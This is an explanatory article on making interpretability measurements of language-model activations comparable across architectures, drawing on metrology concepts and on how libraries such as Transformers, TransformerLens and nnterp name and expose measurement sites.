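# Making interpretability measurements comparable across model architectures

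## What do researchers measure inside a language model, and why do they compare models?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. In a language model, researchers measure activations, each of which is a vector of numbers that the model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word) at one point in its computation. They reduce these vectors to quantities they can report, such as a length, a score along some direction or the strength of a learned pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for this work, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behavior, modifying that behavior, and predicting how models will act in situations nobody has tried.

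Many of these uses involve more than one model, and scores from different models can be hard to compare. Suppose a researcher has a direction for positive sentiment in each of two models, gives both the same film review, and computes the same score, called a projection, in each. The score is 4 in model A and 900 in model B. Model B may represent the review as far more positive, the scores may differ only in scale, like one length in metres and in millimetres, or they may not describe the same thing at all. The researcher has two readings but has not yet fixed what metrology, the science of measurement, calls the measurand, which is the quantity intended to be measured.

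These figures are invented, but real gaps like this are easy to find. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate hospital notes about one group of diseases from notes about the others. The typical difference between groups had a length of 18.1 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Google's smaller Gemma-3-4B-it.

### One token's path through a decoder

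Most current language models are decoders, which compute a probability for every possible next token given a stretch of text. As an example, we will follow "is", the last token in the text "The capital city of France is".

The model starts by looking up the token's embedding, a row of a learned matrix. This is a vector of d numbers, where d is 2,048 in Meta's small LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4,096 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which the model's sublayers add their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as the plain sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, a channel that does no processing of its own. In a common design each step has the form

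x_(l+1) = x_l + f(N(x_l))

Here x_l is the token's residual stream after l sublayers, so x_0 is the embedding. N is a normalization step that rescales the vector, and f is the sublayer. The addition is coordinate by coordinate, so the sublayer's output is added to the old vector without replacing it.

A layer usually contains one attention sublayer and one MLP, or feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens, so its f also depends on the earlier tokens, which the short formula leaves out. Each attention head compares a query vector computed from "is" with key vectors computed from "is" and each earlier token. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. This is how information about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP works on one token at a time. It maps the vector into a larger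 space (8,192 coordinates in LLaMA-3.2-1B), applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to d coordinates.

Normalization matters more for measurement than its modest role suggests. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give the usual version, RMSNorm, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector:

N(x)_j = g_j · x_j / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

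The gain g_j is a learned multiplier for coordinate j, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two coordinates and gains of 1, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). Ignoring ε, the vector (30, 40) also becomes (0.85, 1.13). The sublayer therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but almost no information about its length. Models also differ in where they place this step, which has its own effects.

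After the last sublayer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. Because the stream is a sum, *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) can write the logits as the normalized sum of the embeddings, all the attention outputs and all the MLP outputs, multiplied by W_U.

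Introductions to the subject often drop N. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) omits it from the update formula for brevity, and Elhage and colleagues omit it because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighboring weights. This simplification is reasonable for tracing what each layer passes to which other layers, but poor for comparing magnitudes because it leaves out the variable scaling.

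### Four kinds of reading

The simplest measurement is the size of an activation, either the length of the whole vector (its norm, written ‖x‖) or the value of a single coordinate. Mao and colleagues fed LLaMA-3.2-1B short sequences of random tokens and found that a few coordinates of the first token reach magnitudes of around 400. An MLP near the start of the network produces these large values. Researchers can measure activation size without a theory of what the model represents, but it reveals little about content, since the large values in this experiment appeared even though the tokens had no meaning together.

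A projection is more selective. It states how far an activation x extends along a chosen direction v:

projection = x · v / ‖v‖

For x = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the dot product is 8, the length of v is 2, and the projection is 4. The standard way to find a direction is to contrast two sets of texts. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template for a one-line film review with positive or negative adjectives, recorded the residual stream at each adjective, and subtracted the average for the negative words from the average for the positive ones. They called the projection onto this kind of direction the "sentiment activation". Its highest and lowest values were also interpretable in text very different from film reviews. For example, a direction found from just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives picked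 out emotionally charged words in a French translation of Harry Potter.

A projection on such a sentiment direction is repeatable, but it leaves out most of what changes between a happy text and a sad one. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote up 221 events with a good and a bad outcome, each in four tones and for four audiences, and ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The average good-minus-bad difference pointed almost the same way for every tone and audience. For an individual pair of texts, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience.

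The third reading comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives z, a long list with one value for each unit. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, by summing the columns of W_dec, weighted by the values in z. Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing the size of z or by keeping only its k largest entries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public collection of SAEs for seven Qwen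 models. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B expand 4,096 coordinates into about 64,000 units, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did similar work for every layer and sublayer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

A unit of this dictionary is called a latent, which is different from a feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model is thought to represent internally, such as "this text is in French". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as something the SAE has learned, not as a feature of the data, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) adds only that a latent *may* encode a feature. The clinical study shows why this distinction matters. For each group of diseases, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten latents that best separated its notes from the rest. All ten were active on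 full hospital notes, by design, but in the Qwen models only two to three were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". These latents respond to something other than mention of the disease, so a label like "circulatory disease latent" would be misleading.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation and records how the output changes. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on the prompt about France and on "The capital city of Italy is", stores the activations from both runs, then repeats the France run with one component's activation replaced by its counterpart from the Italy run. If the logit for "Paris" falls relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carried information the answer depends on. Researchers can also delete the part of an activation that lies along a direction, or add a multiple of that direction, which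 they call steering. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction during a review-classification task, the model lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance.

Size, projection and latent activation describe what is present, but only an intervention tests whether the output depends on it. Activations often contain information that the output does not depend on. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined arithmetic concepts, such as the carry digit, in three models. They could decode the concept from unaltered activations in 89 percent of the combinations of model, task, layer and concept. They then applied a stricter sequence of tests to 1,330 cases, which also checked whether the activations formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the concept, and whether the output depended on it. Only 46 cases, about 3.5 percent,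 passed every test. Kumar and colleagues call this count conservative because a case had to clear every threshold.

### What depends on comparing models

Developers replace their models often and don't want to start over each time. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the projection on some "deception" direction exceeds 50. That threshold is meaningful only in the model it was set for. In the next release, it may produce constant alarms if the residual stream vectors are twice as long, or none if they are half as long.

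The evidence on whether tools transfer between closely related models is mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on Gemma 3 to MedGemma, a version with further medical training, and attributed one of their results for the 4B model to the borrowed dictionary rather than the model. They also trained a new SAE on II-Medical-8B, a medical model in the Qwen family, and compared its disease directions with those from the parent model's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.835, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is close, but comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent is about the easiest case. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team fine-tuned a separate version of every SAE for the instruction-tuned models, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the originals.

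A developer who has trained a model further may also want to audit what the training changed inside it, including changes that no behavioral test was designed to catch. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists three preliminary notes on this kind of "model diffing" between October 2024 and February 2025. Two of them use crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the activations of two or more models or layers at once. These audits compare how strong a latent is in each model, so they depend on strength meaning the same thing in both.

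Researchers also make claims about language models in general. A universality claim is that separately trained models contain the same feature, geometry or mechanism. Rai and colleagues note that much detailed work has used toy or small models, and that if its findings are universal, they transfer to large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, each model needs its own investigation.

Poorly chosen units can hide a true general claim or produce a false one. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they steered with unscaled strengths at a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily with model size across the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, a pattern that could be reported as an emergent ability. They then set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length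 and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Steering still worked at every size, but no significant trend remained, although their data are still compatible with a moderate upward slope. They argue that the field has plenty of phenomena but too few comparable measurements.

### Possible reasons for 4 and 900

Several explanations of the opening puzzle are now available, and more than one may hold at once.

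The researcher may have read the two models at different measurement sites. A measurement site is the point in the computation where someone reads an activation, and moving it can change a number drastically, even within one model. Mao and colleagues found large coordinates, around 400, at the output of one MLP, and these result from a single coordinate of about 8.8 at that MLP's normalized input. Depth has a similar effect. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the projections that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied grew 130-fold from the first layer to the last. Some measurements barely change with the site, however. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes, which are small trained readouts, that recover the grammatical links in a sentence from the residual stream before and after normalization. The best scores were 0.7755 before normalization and 0.7741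 after.

Scale is another candidate. Normalization removes length, so a model of the kind described above would compute practically the same logits if every embedding and sublayer output were ten times larger. Training leaves models at very different scales. Kumar and colleagues found that residual stream vectors were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama at matched depths, although the vectors have 4,096 coordinates in all three. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also reports large differences between model families at the first layer. It found similar values across three generations of OLMo models and attributes the similarity to an inherited training recipe.

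Researchers can also easily misidentify the cause of a difference in scale between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports needing steering strengths of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the two SAEs' decoder directions. But its steering formula divides out that length, so longer residual stream vectors in Gemma seem a better explanation.

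The coordinates may not correspond between models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that you can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. So the architecture doesn't tie coordinate 7 of model A to coordinate 7 of model B. If the researcher found the sentiment direction in A and copied its numbers into B, the 900 may have nothing to do with sentiment.

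Even when two models are given the same review, the text they process may also differ. Models split text into tokens differently. According to Kumar and colleagues, every integer up to 999 is a single token for Llama 3.1, but for GPT-J that holds only up to 520, so "the activation at the number" can be ambiguous. Chat models also usually wrap the user's text in formatting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B identical prompts with and without this formatting, and the internal shift caused by assigning the model a medical specialty was 3.5 times larger without it.

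Finally, the two directions may track different features that share a name. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to compute a sentiment direction in one layer of a small model, GPT-2, and the cosine similarity between pairs of results ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. They took the results to be noisy approximations of a single direction, which is plausible when the model and the examples are the same. There is less reason to assume this when two laboratories use different models and different example texts. If one laboratory's happy texts are also more casual than its sad ones, its direction will probably mix tone with sentiment, and no conversion factor would then turn 4 into 900.

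## What does metrology require before two readings can be compared?

People who measure steel rods and blood samples have worked on the same problem as the researcher with 4 and 900 for much longer. Their agreed terms are in the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). The committee brings together eight international organizations, including the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The 2012 text is a lightly corrected version of the 2008 third edition.

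### The quantity you want and the quantity you measured

The VIM's second edition defined the measurand as the "particular quantity subject to measurement". The third changed this to the "quantity intended to be measured". An annotation to JCGM's online entry for *measurand* explains that the wording changed because the quantity someone measures may not be the one they intend to measure. If the two have separate names, it is often possible to calculate the intended quantity from the measured one.

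JCGM's example is a steel rod. The measurand is its length at 20 °C, but the room and the rod are at 23 °C. Steel expands as it warms, so even a perfect instrument gives a length that is too large. The correction is

L₂₀ = L₂₃ / (1 + 3α)

where α is the expansion coefficient of steel, roughly 0.000012 per degree. A rod that measures 1.000036 m at 23 °C is therefore 1.000000 m long at 20 °C. This correction makes sense only because someone specified 20 °C. If the customer had asked simply for "the length of the rod", both numbers would be right.

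Temperature can also affect the instrument: a warm micrometer gives a different reading for a rod that has not changed. The 2023 draft of the fourth edition of JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* uses the micrometer's temperature as an example of an influence quantity, which affects the result without affecting the quantity being measured. JCGM's companion guide on uncertainty uses the term more broadly, to include things that alter the measured quantity itself. The broader meaning is more useful for language models, because changing the prompt changes the activation and not just the reading of it.

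Even with a perfect instrument and no interference, some uncertainty can remain because the definition is loose. A metal sheet is slightly thicker in some places than in others, so "the thickness of the sheet" fits a range of values. Definitional uncertainty is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. JCGM notes that it is the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand, and a better instrument cannot reduce it. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) gives the example of the diameter of a drilled hole. "Diameter" is a sufficient definition for rough work, but a hole that is not perfectly round has many diameters, so precise work requires choosing one of them or a rule for averaging them.

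### Results can be comparable and still disagree

A laboratory can find out how far to trust an instrument by measuring the same thing repeatedly. The spread of the results shows the measurement's repeatability if the procedure, operator, instrument and place stay the same and little time passes. It shows reproducibility, which is usually worse, if the place, operator and instrument change.

Neither test would reveal an error that all the instruments share, so laboratories also calibrate. The VIM defines calibration in two steps, and IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) reprints that definition for accredited laboratories. The laboratory first records what its instrument shows for standards whose values and uncertainties it knows, then uses that record to convert later indications into results. If a balance shows 100.3 g for a 100.0 g standard, the laboratory can correct its readings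 without adjusting the balance.

A measurement standard gets its value from calibration against a better standard, which was itself calibrated against a better one, and so on. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of these calibrations relates it to a stated reference. Each calibration in the chain adds to the result's uncertainty.

Two results for the same kind of quantity are metrologically comparable when they are traceable to the same reference. JCGM's entry for *metrological comparability* gives the example of the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London. The results are comparable when both are traceable to the metre, even though the distances are not equal.

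Compatibility is a different property, and it applies to results for one and the same measurand. Two results a and b are compatible if their difference is small next to its uncertainty:

|a − b| ≤ k · √(u_a² + u_b²)

Here u_a and u_b are the standard uncertainties of the two results, k is a chosen multiple, often 2, and the formula assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose two laboratories measure the rod, each with a standard uncertainty of 10 micrometres, and the second forgets the temperature correction. Their results differ by 36 micrometres, but the largest compatible difference for k = 2 is about 28. Both results are traceable to the metre and therefore comparable, but they are not compatible, so the laboratories have reason to look for a mistake. Agreement can be weak evidence, because a laboratory can make almost any two results compatible by stating a large enough uncertainty.

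Two readings must be comparable before we can judge whether they agree. Without a common reference, we can't conclude anything about agreement from readings of 4 and 900, or even from two readings of 4.

### When the procedure defines the quantity

Some quantities are defined only by the way people measure them. A Rockwell C hardness tester presses a diamond cone into steel with set forces and converts the depth of the dent into a number. A tester with a steel ball and another force gives a number on a different scale, and there are only approximate tables for converting between the two.

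A similar case in clinical chemistry is the activity of the enzyme alanine transaminase in blood, which doctors use as a sign of liver damage. The laboratory measures how fast the enzyme works, which depends on the temperature, the acidity and the supply of chemicals. In its 2023 draft, JCGM therefore includes the reference procedure, published by the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry in 2002, in the name of the quantity. Under the draft, results for quantities of this type can be compared only if they come from the same procedure.

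Many interpretability readings are defined only relative to the tool that produced them. The strength of an SAE latent, for example, has no meaning apart from its SAE. Two laboratories can compare latent strengths directly if they use the same model and the same published SAE, but if each trains its own SAE, they cannot assume that the strengths correspond, even for the same model.

Taken literally, JCGM's rule would forbid comparing latents between models, since nobody can apply model A's dictionary unchanged to a model whose vectors have a different number of coordinates. One option is to define the procedure by the instrument's specification instead of the particular instrument. Two hardness testers use different diamonds cut to the same specification, and two SAEs could likewise be trained with the same recipe on the same texts. But toolmakers can show that two such diamonds give nearly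 the same hardness for one block of steel. Anyone who relies on a common SAE recipe needs to show something similar, starting with repeated training on a single model.

### Metrology's questions about an activation

| Concept | Question about an activation reading |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Which property of the model should the number describe? |
| Correction | Can we calculate that property from what we recorded? |
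| Influence quantity | What else changes the number, such as chat formatting, earlier tokens or numerical precision? |
| Definitional uncertainty | How many different readings fit our description? |
| Repeatability | Does the same code on the same machine return the same number? |
| Reproducibility | Can another team get the number from our written description, with its own code? |
| Calibration | For which cases with known answers have we checked the instrument? |
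| Traceability | Which documented steps connect the number to a stated reference? |
| Comparability | Is the other model's number traceable to the same reference? |
| Compatibility | If both numbers describe one measurand, do they agree within their uncertainty? |

Repeating a measurement of a steel rod's length takes care, but a program that runs twice on the same machine usually returns the same activation to several digits. Calibration is routine for lengths but harder for activation readings, because no agreed standard contains a known amount of, for example, sentiment. Reports of activation readings can therefore look very precise even when most of their uncertainty comes from an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured.

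Metrology's concepts apply to most interpretability research, though one could reasonably object to using them for activation values alone. The 2023 draft covers only empirical properties and excludes mathematical ones, such as how many divisors an integer has. An activation seems to be mathematical in this sense, because exact arithmetic determines it once someone fixes the model's weights and input tokens. But researchers usually want to know more than the activation's value, such as how strongly a model represents sentiment in film reviews. The answer depends on which reviews they sample, how they find the sentiment direction and whether that direction tracks anything else, all of which are empirical matters with the usual sources of error.

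### Three versions of "residual norm at layer 10"

Suppose a paper reports the "residual norm at layer 10" of a model. In the notation used earlier, x_l is the residual stream after l sublayers, and each layer has two sublayers. Some programmers count layers from 1 and others from 0, and the reading could come from the start of the layer, between attention and the MLP, or the end. The phrase could therefore refer to any of five vectors, x₁₈ to x₂₂.

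The choice can matter. If norms grew at a steady rate and by as much as the projections in Qwen3-8B-Base, 130-fold over 36 layers, x₂₂ would be about a third longer than x₁₈. The phrase also doesn't specify which token to read. Very large values at the first token are common. In a hypothetical 20-token text where the first token has a norm of 400 and the others have norms of 10, the mean is 29.5 and the median is 10.

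A tighter version removes these choices by specifying the norm as ‖x₂₀‖ at the last token of the text, directly after the tenth layer adds its MLP output. Another programmer now knows where to take the reading, but must still choose which texts to use, whether to wrap them in chat formatting, which release of the model to run, at what numerical precision, and how to combine the results from many texts.

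The third version also settles those. A team takes the published weights of LLaMA-3.2-1B and 1,000 listed texts, puts the beginning-of-text marker before each text, and adds no chat formatting. It runs the model in 32-bit arithmetic, records ‖x₂₀‖ at the last token of each text, and reports the median. Two teams that follow this procedure should get almost the same number, and if they don't, at least one has probably made a mistake.

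Some purposes need less detail. A researcher who only wants to know whether norms are nearer to 10 or to 1,000 can use the second version, just as "diameter" is enough for a rough hole. More detail also narrows the result, because the third version describes the model's behavior on those 1,000 texts and may be a poor guide to its behavior on others.

Detail alone also doesn't make the reading comparable with one from another model. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so the tenth layer is past the middle of the first model and in the first third of the second. A team could apply the third version to both models, changing only the weights, and get two reproducible numbers without showing that they represent the same property.

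### "Is this the same feature?" is a classification

In its 2023 draft, JCGM sorts properties by the comparisons they allow. One length can be twice another, so length is a ratio quantity. Celsius temperature is an interval quantity, because differences between temperatures can be compared but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Mohs hardness only ranks minerals. A nominal property, such as blood group, only allows us to judge whether two cases are equivalent.

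A projection on a sentiment direction may measure sentiment only on an interval scale, where differences can be compared but ratios cannot. A projection of zero means that the activation is perpendicular to the direction, and a neutral review need not have that value, so a review that projects to 8 is not necessarily twice as positive as one that projects to 4. Between models, even differences have no shared unit, so readings of 900 in model B and 4 in model A don't show that B's is 225 times as positive.

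Whether two features are the same is a question of class membership rather than amount, so it concerns a nominal property. The draft fourth edition has a new chapter on nominal properties and uses the term "examination" for determining them. The chapter also has entries for examination uncertainty, examination standards and the traceability of examinations, so the requirements for a classification are similar to those for a measurement.

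The distinction between examination and measurement is useful because interpretability papers often support an examination with a measurement. For example, the cosine similarity of 0.835 between the disease directions of II-Medical-8B and its parent model measures an angle. To conclude that the directions represent the same features, researchers must choose a threshold and test how often it misclassifies pairs whose relation is already known. The examination must also come before any comparison of strengths, since a stronger "deception" latent in model B means little if it is not the same feature as the one in model A.

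ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) listed the draft fourth edition as "Not Published" during a ballot of national standards bodies that ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. No notice of publication seems to have appeared by early December, so the third edition is still in force. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee will consider only editorial comments for the fourth edition and keep technical ones for the next, so the chapter on examinations will probably survive if the members approve the text.

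Metrologists still disagree about some of their own terms. When JCGM asked its members whether "measurement" should include examinations, some had strong opinions on each side. The ballot text, also circulated in Slovenia as SIST's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps the existing definitions of measurement and metrology. At a webinar in July 2025, about 450 people gave their opinion on redefining "measurement uncertainty" as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after a measurement. Two thirds were in favor, but half wanted more justification, and the working group kept the old statistical definition.

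### Proposals for AI

Metrologists have begun to discuss AI. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on it in November 2025 and concluded that metrology and AI need a shared terminology and that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination tasks.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the most general proposal from the AI side. Perrier argues that most AI evaluation results cannot be compared, and divides an AI system into five layers that need different kinds of measurement: hardware, software, the model, its behavior, and its social effects. Engineers can measure a chip's power use in watts, traceable to international units. For a property such as trustworthiness, Perrier looks to psychometrics, which infers hidden traits from patterns of test answers. Anyone reporting a measurement would have to state, among other things,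 which objects it covers, which number system it uses, and how it assigns numbers to objects.

Applying that requirement to activation readings would be useful. But Perrier's work is a research programme, and it is least developed where interpretability needs it most. Perrier counts reading a weight as direct measurement and concedes that the meaning of the value may remain unclear. At the model layer, Perrier leaves it to a future theory to relate such numbers to learned representations. The programme therefore gives no rule for deciding whether 4 and 900 are values of the same quantity.

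Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, makes a narrower argument and tests it. Suppose several models learn to measure the same quantity, and all of them pass the usual checks. The measurement is stable if every pair of them, m₁ and m₂, agrees on every observation o in every context c where the quantity keeps its meaning:

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

The sign ≈ allows legitimate conversions of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, so 4 and 900 could be a stable pair if the same conversion worked for every review.

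Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors, then tested them on a later period. The models had similar average errors, about equally reliable confidence estimates, and similar sensitivity to added noise. A standard evaluation would have treated them as interchangeable, even though the gap between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature and so was not just random error. Žliobaitė concludes that no test of a single model can establish stability, and that researchers should train several versions and compare them.

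The experiment proves with a counterexample that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal measurement, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because it used only two simple models and sensor sets chosen for the demonstration. The definition doesn't specify how much disagreement is acceptable, and Žliobaitė leaves statistical guarantees to later work. Real thermometers also differ systematically, but a laboratory can calibrate them against a better thermometer. A sentiment probe has no such standard, so a similar disagreement between two probes would be harder to correct.

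In Žliobaitė's experiment the learned model is the instrument, whereas in interpretability the language model is usually the object of study and the instrument is a probe, a direction or an SAE. Training ten sentiment probes on model A and comparing their readings would be a fair test of stability. Tigges and colleagues came close to this test with five methods in GPT-2, although they compared directions more than readings. Comparing a probe in model A with a probe in model B changes both the instrument and the object, so even perfect stability within each model would not show that the two probes measure the same feature.

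## Do components with the same name compute the same thing?

The tighter versions of "residual norm at layer 10" used an equation to specify where to measure. In practice, researchers give a program the name of a model component, and the program returns whatever vector passes through that component. The people who write a model's code choose these names for their own convenience, so two teams can use the same name for different operations or different names for the same operation.

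### Three ways to find a site

Many researchers run open models with Transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains code for many architectures. The library represents a model as a tree of modules, which are named parts such as an attention sublayer or a normalization step. To read an activation, a researcher attaches a hook, a small function that copies a module's output each time the module runs. This requires knowing the module's path in the tree, which differs between models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.layers`.

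Older versions of TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, avoided this problem by rewriting every model into one shared implementation, HookedTransformer, with the same hook points everywhere. A hook point is the name under which a library exposes a measurement site. Code written for one model then worked on all of them. The project has since moved away from this design. Its maintainer, Larson (2026), explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work, support lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible source of bugs.

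The NNsight library leaves the original code in place and intercepts values as the model runs. The researcher therefore studies the model as Hugging Face distributes it, but has to use each architecture's own names for its components.

Newer tools keep the original code and translate the names. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the modules of more than 50 model variants. TransformerBridge, which replaced HookedTransformer as TransformerLens's recommended tool in April 2026, has an adapter for each architecture, a file that lists where Hugging Face keeps each standard component. Larson counts 48 supported architectures and 9,000 models at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families for version 2.0.

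The table shows how Dumas and TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* map some of these paths.

| Component | GPT-2 path | Llama path | nnterp | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention, within a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Normalization before the MLP | `ln_2` | `post_attention_layernorm` | no standard name | `ln2` |
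| Final normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` | `ln_final` |

Standard names are useful in practice. Without them, as Dumas points out, researchers must either accept the limits of one tool or maintain separate code for each architecture. With nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` works in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, so another team can repeat an experiment on a model the first team never studied by changing little more than the model's name. Claims about language models in general depend on this kind of replication, and few people would do it if every model took a week of setup. Mistakes in a public mapping are also more likely to be found than mistakes in one researcher's private script, because many people use the mapping, and a single correction reaches all of them.

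### One name for different operations

Llama, Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 each have a module called `post_attention_layernorm`. Let P stand for the module with that name, x for the residual stream entering a layer, u for the stream after attention and y for the stream leaving the layer. N stands for any other normalization step, each with its own gain. The three layers are:

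Llama: u = x + Attn(N(x)), y = u + MLP(P(u))

Gemma 2: u = x + P(Attn(N(x))), y = u + N(MLP(N(u)))

OLMo 2: u = x + P(Attn(x)), y = u + N(MLP(u))

In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the input of the MLP. TransformerLens therefore maps it to `ln2`, which *TransformerBridge Model Structure* defines as the normalization before the MLP. In the Gemma 2 source code (Hugging Face, 2024), `post_attention_layernorm` instead normalizes the attention output before it is added to the residual stream. The OLMo 2 code (Hugging Face, 2024) applies it in the same place and removes the normalization before attention. The name is accurate in all three models, since the normalization always comes after attention, but it doesn't specify what is normalized.

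Suppose that x is (3, 3), the attention sublayer's output is (0, 1), and all gains are 1. In Llama, P receives the sum of x and the attention output, (3, 4), and returns (0.85, 1.13). In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, P receives only the attention output, (0, 1), and returns (0, 1.41). A researcher who compared the average output of `post_attention_layernorm` across these models would therefore be comparing the normalized total of everything accumulated in the stream with the normalized output of a single attention sublayer.

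Standard names only partly solve this. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, the OLMo 2 adapter maps `post_attention_layernorm` to `ln1`, so the Llama and OLMo 2 modules no longer share a name. But `ln1` now refers to the normalization before attention in Llama and the one after attention in OLMo 2. The same operation can also have different names. Llama's `post_attention_layernorm` is named `feedforward_layernorm` in Apertus, an otherwise similar model.

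"Attention output" can also mean different things in different models. In Llama, each layer adds the attention module's output directly to the residual stream. In Gemma 2, the layer normalizes that output first. Because nnterp's `attentions_output` reads the module's output before this normalization, it would return (0, 1) in the example even though Gemma 2 adds (0, 1.41). Splitting the logits into contributions from each sublayer requires the vector that the model adds.

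Documentation can't always resolve these ambiguities, and the code that does the computation is a safer guide than the comments around it. TransformerLens's guide to hook points lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention output. For the Llama layer above, these would be (3, 4) and (0, 1), so the two descriptions can't both be right. In vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, a comment in the OLMo 2 code gives a formula with normalization before each sublayer, whereas Hugging Face documents the same model as normalizing after each one.

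### When an update changes the reading

A software update can also change a site. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models have returned a tensor instead of a tuple, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The tensor is an array of numbers arranged by text, token and coordinate. The tuple was an ordered list whose first item was that array.

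Researchers' scripts commonly used `output[0]` to take the array out of the tuple. With the new output, the same expression selects only the first text in the array. Suppose a researcher runs two equally long texts, with an average residual norm of 10 on the first and 30 on the second, and computes the overall average. The result is 20 with the old version but 10 with the new one, because `output[0]` now drops the second text without an error message.

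nnterp prevents this by returning the array in either case. Reading the code's own declarations might not have helped. Hugging Face's Gemma 2 layer returns a tensor, but the line that declares its output type still promises a tuple.

A more obscure fault affected programs that ran one model in several threads (parallel strands of the same program). To record internal activations, the Transformers library temporarily replaced parts of the model's code and then restored them, so two threads could interfere with each other. In *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, Cyrilvallez (2026) described the recorded outputs of a two-thread test as "fully random". The fix was merged into the main version of the library on February 6, 2026, but the older version 4 series still lacked it later that month. Most interpretability scripts probably use one thread and were never affected.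 Still, the library version is an influence quantity, since two teams with identical weights and prompts can get different readings if their versions differ.

### Is the last hidden state already normalized?

The Transformers library can also return a list called `hidden_states`, which contains the embedding followed by one entry per layer, so GPT-2, with 12 layers, returns 13 entries. In *Last layer hidden state*, a Hugging Face forum user asked whether the final entry comes from before or after the model's final normalization.

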